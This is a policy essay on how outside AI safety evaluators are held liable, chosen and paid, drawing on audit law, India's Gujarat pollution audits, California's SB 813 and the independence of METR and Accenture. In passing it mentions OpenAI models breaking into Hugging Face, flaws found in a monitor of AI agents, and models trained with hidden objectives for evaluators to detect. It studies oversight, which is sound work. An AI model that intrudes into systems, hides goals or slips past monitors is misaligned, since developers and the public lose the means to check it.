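Auditors can also undermine their own disclaimer. In 2023, the buyers of a company said they had overpaid by at least £348,000 because the accountants EAGK had missed a fraud. EAGK's terms contained nearly the same disclaimer, but the court let the claim go ahead. As Travers Smith's *Auditors' disclaimer dodged, for now* explains, EAGK had emailed the buyers directly during the work and addressed to them a certificate that would help set the final price. An AI evaluator that publishes a general disclaimer and then privately briefs a regulator or a large customer might have the same problem.

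### A warning and a weaker reason for care

A reliance disclaimer warns readers to do their own checking or to pay someone for it. ICAEW suggests that lenders who want more assurance could arrange a separate engagement with the auditor. But the disclaimer also frees the reviewer from compensating those readers for a careless mistake, which gives the reviewer less reason to be careful.

An example with invented figures shows how large the second effect can be. A reviewer can save $20,000 by skipping a check. In 8% of reviews, skipping it means missing a fault. Each missed fault costs the client $50,000 and outsiders $5 million.

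| Who can claim from a careless reviewer | Most the reviewer could owe | Average cost to the reviewer of skipping the check |
|---|---|---|
| Only the client | $50,000 | $4,000 |
| The client and outsiders | $5.05 million | $404,000 |
| The client and outsiders, up to a cap | $1 million | $80,000 |

If only the client can claim damages, a reviewer that cares only about money will skip the check, even though skipping it causes average losses of $404,000. Real reviewers also care about their reputation, and auditors answer to regulators.

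A disclaimer matters more when the reader sees it and can act on it, and when the reviewer still owes a duty of care to someone else. Barclays, a large bank, knew what the disclaimer meant and could have tried to hire the auditors itself. Auditors also remain liable to their client, and British company law mostly stops them from excluding that liability for a statutory audit.

The loss of care matters more when readers can't check the work themselves, or when the client wouldn't mind a mistake. Both conditions are likely with AI. Few readers of a system card could test a model for hidden dangerous abilities, and a developer may benefit, at least for a while, if an evaluator misses a fault.

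Accountants disagree about the standard paragraph. ACCA, another professional body, discourages it. ACCA's *The Use of Disclaimers in Audit Reports* argues that it could devalue the audit report, and points out that the SEC doesn't allow it in reports that foreign companies file in the United States. ACCA thinks auditors protect themselves best by following the standards properly. Its insurance broker expected the paragraph to have no direct effect on the price of auditors' insurance. That is only one broker's opinion, but it suggests that the paragraph may change auditors' liability less than either side assumes.

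### What METR and the testing institutes tell readers

METR's 2024 statement that it was not the labs' auditor was almost entirely a warning. METR had done its earlier work under confidentiality agreements and without enough access for a proper evaluation, yet some people believed that it officially oversaw all the leading developers and would speak up if it saw anything seriously concerning.

METR worried about safety-washing, where its name would make developers look safer than anyone had shown them to be, but it was still keen to try auditing. Its small staff limited what it could promise, though it thought developers' unwillingness to share access and information was a bigger obstacle.

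METR's caveat about formal oversight corrected a dangerous belief and probably took little legal protection away from readers, since a member of the public who read its reports would have had a weak claim under either Ultramares or Caparo. But such warnings often fail to reach the people who need them. OpenAI's summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, for example, left out the caveat.

When the British government set up the UK AI Security Institute in 2023, it said that the institute would not aim to declare any system safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards and is not a regulator.

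Developers nevertheless publish the British institute's test results alongside their own evidence about a release, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI did for Sol. Both companies were right to publish the results, but a reader could easily mistake a government test for government approval. Developers could reduce that risk by printing the institute's own one-sentence disclaimer next to each result.

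### Legal protection for developers with a certificate

California considered the opposite design, in which a private reviewer's approval would protect the developer in court. Under the March 2025 version of Senate Bill 813, the state's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence against any claim except intentional misconduct, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

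Legislators first weakened this protection and then dropped it. By May 2025, the bill contained only a rebuttable presumption, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A court would have assumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless an injured person proved otherwise. Later drafts removed the presumption, and the official summary of the final act, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), mentions no legal protection for developers.

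The act became law on 9 September 2026. It gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to organise how "independent verification organizations" are selected and regulated. These organisations will assess the risks of AI systems and report annually to the agency and the legislature. Working groups will help identify standards. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes the framework as voluntary. The legislation Governor Gavin Newsom signed also sets up a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

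Supporters of the early bill liked it because it offered developers a reward instead of a command. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the bill as a predictable way to manage risk without heavy-handed regulation, but urged caution about who would do the certifying. The reward could also help evaluators, who struggle to get enough access, because a developer that needed a certificate would have a reason to let them in.

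The California Senate Judiciary Committee argued against immunity in its analysis of the bill because liability encourages companies to be careful and lets injured people recover their losses. The committee's staff also thought the checks on certifiers were weak. The bill set no threshold for a certifier's independence from the AI industry, and applicants would have audited their own independence. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier and estimated that only a handful of organisations had the necessary expertise. Both the California Chamber of Commerce and the state's consumer attorneys opposed the bill.

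The attorney general could have revoked a certifier's designation after a certified model caused significant harm. But the defence depended on whether the model was certified at the time of the injury, so the first victims would still have lost their claims.

Immunity would also have given mutual reliance legal backing, because a developer could have taken less care once the certifier was satisfied. It is still "notoriously difficult" to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), so certifiers may make mistakes too often for this to be tolerable. The rebuttable presumption would have been less harmful, but to overcome it an injured person would have needed evidence held mostly by the company.

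Without legal protection, developers have less reason to volunteer for California's scheme. Governments could offer a different reward. Brundage and colleagues suggest making audits a condition of selling AI to the public sector, with stricter requirements for uses such as health and defence. A developer would then gain customers from a good review while remaining liable for the harm its models cause.

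### Liability for stated findings

A middle course would make reviewers liable for specific findings, up to a limit, and let them disclaim everything else. Cardozo's distinction between facts and opinions is a workable way to separate the two, since an evaluator can be sure which tests it ran but can't guarantee a forecast about a technology that nobody fully understands.

| Statement in a review | Is the reviewer liable if it proves wrong? |
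|---|---|
| "We sent a test prompt to the filters on every platform." | Yes |
| "The test machines could not reach the internet on 1 March." | Yes, if a careful check would have shown otherwise |
| "We did not examine biological weapons." | Not for harm from biological weapons |
| "We think the risk of sabotage is very low." | No, provided that the reviewer honestly believed it and had real grounds |

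The review would name who may rely on these statements and for what purpose, such as the developer's board when it decides whether to release the system. This follows Caparo and keeps the number of possible claims small.

If Irregular had signed the second statement before Anthropic's security tests, knowing it would have to pay for a careless mistake, it would have had a good reason to try the connection first.

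Capped liability can still give reviewers a financial reason to do the check. In the earlier example, with a cap of $1 million, skipping the check costs the reviewer $80,000 on average, four times what it saves. Any cap above $250,000 would be enough. But if skipping the check caused a missed fault in only 1% of reviews, the cap would have to exceed $2 million. It would have to be higher still if injured readers often failed to discover or prove the mistake.

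A small nonprofit couldn't pay such sums without insurance. An insurer might insist on sound methods, but a fully insured reviewer has less reason to be careful. The reviewer should therefore pay the first part of any claim itself. Insurers might not sell this cover, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from policies. They also propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices, without leaving a gap in liability. This protection is compatible with liability for negligence, since a reviewer who did the agreed checks properly would not have been negligent.

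Liability could make reviews less informative. An evaluator worried about lawsuits might report only that it ran certain tests and leave out its view of the overall risk, which is often what readers most want to know. Protecting honest opinions from liability should reduce this problem. Setting a minimum scope before the work starts would stop evaluators from narrowing their factual findings so much to avoid liability that the findings are no longer useful.

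Developers might also sue evaluators that criticise them. A small organisation might not publish anything like METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report if it expected an expensive lawsuit. Reviewers should therefore be liable for careless reassurance but not for a warning given in good faith, even if the danger turned out to be smaller than they thought. This would encourage caution and perhaps cause some false alarms, which seems acceptable when the danger is a catastrophe.

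None of this would do much for people hurt by a dangerous model. Ultramares and Caparo both concerned people who lost money after relying on an auditor's statement. Victims of an AI-assisted attack would probably never have heard of the evaluator, let alone relied on its report. Cardozo noted that a careless manufacturer could already be liable to strangers for bodily harm, but he refused to treat careless words the same way. A court might treat an AI safety review differently, because the review is meant to prevent physical harm. Until one does, victims would mostly have to seek compensation from the developer, so a reviewer's approval should not cancel the developer's liability.

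## Who chooses and pays the evaluators

An evaluator that hopes for more work from a developer has a reason to review that developer leniently, even if the evaluator could be sued for carelessness. The best evidence on how much this incentive matters comes from pollution auditors in India.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the state of Gujarat have needed a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's emissions and reported them to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An auditor who reported a violation could expect the plant to hire someone else next time.

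Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that this system was largely corrupt. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when the true share was 59%. Auditors therefore wrongly passed at least 88% of the plants that exceeded the limit. The reported readings tended to fall just below the limit, which suggests that auditors started with a passing result and chose readings to match.

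For the experiment, the researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and moved a random half of them to a new system for two years. The new system differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was higher than plants had typically been paying.
3. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, and the auditors knew this might happen.
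4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on an index of air and water pollutants, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

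These results don't show which change mattered most, because random assignment, central payment and repeat checks all started together. Only the accuracy pay came later. The higher fee may also have helped, since an auditor who is paid too little to measure properly will be tempted to invent the numbers. A developer that agreed to repeat checks but kept choosing its own evaluator would be adopting one part of a package that the researchers tested only as a whole.

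According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from 3ie, which promotes the use of such studies, the regulator approved the changes in advance and had its own people on the study team. In 2015 the regulator made random assignment part of the audit scheme for the whole state. It is much less clear whether the repeat checks and pay for accuracy lasted, or whether auditors have stayed honest without researchers watching.

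Two features of the Gujarat study also make its result hard to transfer to AI. The engineers could measure a chimney's emissions again and get close to the right answer, but nobody has a true value for how likely a model is to sabotage its developer. And the plants had reason to fear an honest report because the regulator could shut them down, whereas an honest report on an AI model usually goes to executives who remain free to release the model.

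### Where AI evaluators get their money

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its donors include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. The UK institute and the European AI Office therefore help pay for METR's work, though they are also two of the public bodies best placed to give a second opinion on it.

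METR accepts free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. It would be odd for an evaluator to pay a developer to test its product, but METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering. A developer that withdrew them could disrupt work unrelated to evaluating that developer. METR could reduce this dependence by accepting free tokens only for evaluations and paying for the rest.

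METR could probably afford to. In late 2025, it was looking for about $5 million for each of three main areas of work in the coming year, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). By August 2026, it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, according to *Updates*, its list of publications. Donors may spread those commitments over several years, but money is unlikely to be METR's main constraint for now.

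Apollo Research takes the opposite approach and generally asks its clients for a fair market price. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out pay that depends on the result, as well as grants and investments from the organisations Apollo evaluates. It also bars staff with a financial interest in a client from working on that client's evaluation. These rules address bribes and shareholdings but not the hope of another contract, which was the main problem in Gujarat. Apollo's public argument with OpenAI over access does at least show that an evaluator with this business model can criticise a developer.

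The largest sums come from Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the testing of models and safeguards. Anthropic's minimum share would average $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR raised in those six months.

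Anthropic will pay for this work directly, although it thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources once they exist. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code. Accenture earns much of its income from helping businesses and governments adopt AI. A damaging report on Claude could upset Anthropic and make Accenture's other clients nervous about a product they had just installed.

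Taxpayers fund the testing institutes. The British government gave £100 million in 2023 to the task force that became its institute, while Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American one in 2024. These figures are old, but the gap in funding helps explain why developers and donors matter so much in the United States.

### Anthropic's independence tests and the accountants' rules

Anthropic requires the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to have significant expertise, including knowledge of how evaluations can mislead, and no conflict of interest. Reviewers must also have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic rules out teams whose "revenue, reputation and success depend entirely" on the favour of Anthropic and similar companies.

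Since Anthropic changed its policy in April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. This is a useful check, but the Trust can only accept or refuse the reviewers it is offered. If Anthropic proposed only agreeable reviewers, the Trust could not appoint a tougher one.

Accountants have had much longer to close such gaps. The table compares Anthropic's tests with some of the main rules for auditors of listed companies.

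| | Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Auditors of listed companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | In the US, a committee of independent directors, which also sets the fee |
| Shareholdings | None for the organisation, the reviewers or their superiors | None for the firm, the audit team or their immediate families |
| Personal ties | Reviewers and their superiors can't be related to, live with or be in a relationship with anyone at Anthropic | US rules mainly cover relatives in financial or senior jobs at the client |
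| Dependence on fees | Must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies | Under the international ethics code, extra safeguards if one client provides over 15% of fees two years running |
| Other work for the client | No specific rule | US law bans several kinds, including bookkeeping and internal audit |
| Time limit | None | In the US, the lead partner must hand over after five years |

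Anthropic's rule on personal ties is stricter than the American one in some ways, because it covers every employee and anyone who lives with one. Its rule on money is far looser, because an evaluator that got 90% of its income from AI developers would not depend on them "entirely", even though it could hardly survive without that income.

The lack of a rule on other work matters most for Accenture. American legislators banned auditors from doing much of this work for the companies they audit after the collapse of Enron, an energy company. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Accenture began as the consulting side of the Andersen group, though it broke away in 2000 and had no part in the audit.

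An American auditor may buy a client's products as an ordinary customer, but a joint business venture with the client would normally disqualify it. By that standard, Accenture would struggle to qualify as Anthropic's auditor. Whether it would meet Anthropic's own criteria is less clear. Accenture doesn't depend on Anthropic, because most of its income comes from elsewhere, but it is a big customer, and whether that gives it a "financial interest" in Anthropic depends on how broadly one reads the phrase.

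The policy's tests apply to reviewers of Risk Reports, not to every evaluator who works inside the company. Anthropic has announced a shorter standard for evaluators in general, who shouldn't hold equity in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence will be difficult for an evaluator who works in Anthropic's offices on its computers.

### The case against METR as a check on Anthropic

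METR turns down developers' money, which makes it look like the most independent of the private evaluators, but SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this impression is badly wrong. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) responds to Amodei's plan to embed METR at Anthropic, which Amodei compared to the way supervisors sometimes work inside banks.

Gyges's main objection concerns personal ties, and much of the evidence comes from METR's own disclosures. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw, and that the evaluators' managers matter too because they control the evaluators' careers.

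The second objection is METR's size. METR told journalists it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges doubts that enough of the 35 evaluate models to record what Anthropic is doing, let alone restrain it.

Gyges also questions METR's finances. The free tokens are worth millions of dollars. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR has mostly cut its connection with Coefficient, but it received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

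Finally, Anthropic can end the arrangement. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, but an evaluator that annoys Anthropic may simply lose its access.

The ties extend to OpenAI. METR investigated how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). The article also notes that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials replied that the field has always been small and that people from the leading developers are well suited to evaluating models.

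That reply explains the ties but doesn't make them harmless. METR's published work is a better defence, because friends who wanted to protect these companies would not have published such criticism. METR criticised Anthropic in May and expected it to change the public report. It criticised the company again in November, after Gyges wrote. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents.

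Gyges's argument about staffing is weaker. METR now lists 25 technical staff, and in the spring it was hiring researchers from leading doctoral programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. That is enough people for a few serious investigations a year, but far from enough to follow everything at one large developer, and METR works with several.

METR's good record doesn't resolve the concern about access, however. Its criticism so far has caused Anthropic some embarrassment, but nobody knows what either side would do if a finding threatened to stop a major release. Only a law, or a contract that Anthropic couldn't end early, would remove the fear of losing access.

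Gyges's argument is stronger against Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors than against METR's reviews. METR has warned readers more than once not to mistake its work for formal oversight, so the accusation that it was complicit in a "malicious lie" seems unfair. But Gyges also sensibly suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result, which would be cheap. METR already promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove. An outside review would show readers how close the "strong social ties" are, such as whether they are old friendships or shared households.

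### What the EU Code and the White House accord require

The EU Code covers the choice of evaluators more fully than their payment. A developer that signs it picks its own outside evaluators. If it can't find a qualified one, it must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. After release, it must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. METR's free tokens are therefore partly in line with European policy, at least where METR uses them to test the model.

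The American commitment requires much less. Anthropic describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, as a pledge by companies to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. As described, a developer could keep this pledge by hiring a firm that it chose, paid and could dismiss.

White House officials seemed content with that at the time. One told Axios that the leading companies had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models" if they thought the situation was so dire. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that voluntary transparency was welcome but depended only on the companies' goodwill.

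### Four ways to take the choice or the money away from developers

Other industries have separated the reviewer from the client in several ways, and an AI scheme could combine them.

| Proposal | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry levy | The developer, unless another rule applies | All developers, through a compulsory fee | British financial firms pay for their own regulators |
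| Assignment by a regulator | The regulator, by lottery or judgement | A central pool | The Gujarat experiment |
| Supervisor of auditors | The developer or its board | The developer; a levy funds the supervisor | The PCAOB inspects American auditors' work |
| Public institute | The government | Taxpayers | The UK AI Security Institute |

Developers could easily afford a levy. If developers with a combined revenue of $100 billion paid 0.1% of it, they would raise $100 million a year, more than METR's whole fundraising drive. Payment has to be compulsory, because a developer could leave a voluntary pool as soon as it disliked a report. But a levy alone would still let a developer choose a lenient evaluator and have the pool pay for it.

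Elon Musk has suggested a cheaper option, in which American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Developers have the expertise, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. But a rival has its own reasons to find faults, and few companies would show a competitor the unreleased models and training records that matter most.

Scarce expertise is the biggest problem for assignment by lottery. Gujarat had many auditors who could do much the same job. Suppose only six organisations can test a frontier model for sabotage. If two of them sell other services to the developer, one has a manager married to one of the developer's employees, and one lacks secure facilities, only two are left for the lottery. A regulator would lose little by choosing the better one itself. Lotteries would work better for routine checks, such as whether filters are running, because many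 security firms could do them.

A supervisor that checks a sample of auditors' work needs fewer specialists than one that repeats all of it. If an evaluator makes 50 factual claims about its tests and 10 are wrong, a supervisor who rechecks five at random has a 69% chance of finding at least one error. If only one claim is wrong, the chance falls to 10%. Random checks would therefore catch careless evaluators more reliably than single mistakes, and the supervisor would also need to recheck the most important claims every time.

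It is also possible to pay evaluators for accuracy if someone plants faults for them to find. A testing institute could arrange for a developer to switch off a filter on one platform in a test system, or to train a model with a secret goal, and pay evaluators more if they found the fault. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave four teams a model with a hidden objective, and three found it. Such exercises would measure an evaluator's skill without anyone needing to know the true risk of a real model, though an evaluator might get good at finding only the kinds of fault that people plant.

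**Security clearance** favours public institutes, because a private evaluator may need months of government vetting before it can read classified evidence, and the government may refuse. Requiring clearance would also further shrink the list of evaluators a lottery could draw from. A supervisor would need only a few cleared inspectors, but without them it couldn't check reviews of the most dangerous abilities.

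Funders can capture evaluators in different ways under each scheme. Under a levy, no single developer can cut an evaluator's pay, but the industry can lobby to keep the fund small. Having a regulator assign evaluators removes the reward for leniency most directly, because a harsh evaluator is as likely to get the next job as a lenient one.

Supervisors are also vulnerable because their inspectors may want to work for the firms they inspect. In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle SEC charges, partly because its staff had used leaked lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some of the information came through people KPMG had hired from the PCAOB. There are so few AI specialists that a ban on such moves could leave the supervisor unable to recruit, but the supervisor could require inspectors to wait a year before joining a developer.

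A public institute depends on its government's support rather than on developers' fees. The British government has signed cooperation agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, partly in the hope of investment and better public services, so a harsh finding by its institute could be unwelcome to ministers as well as to the company. The institute also relies on developers for access. A legal right of access, together with a duty to publish its main findings by a fixed date, would make it harder for the developer or the government to suppress unfavorable results.
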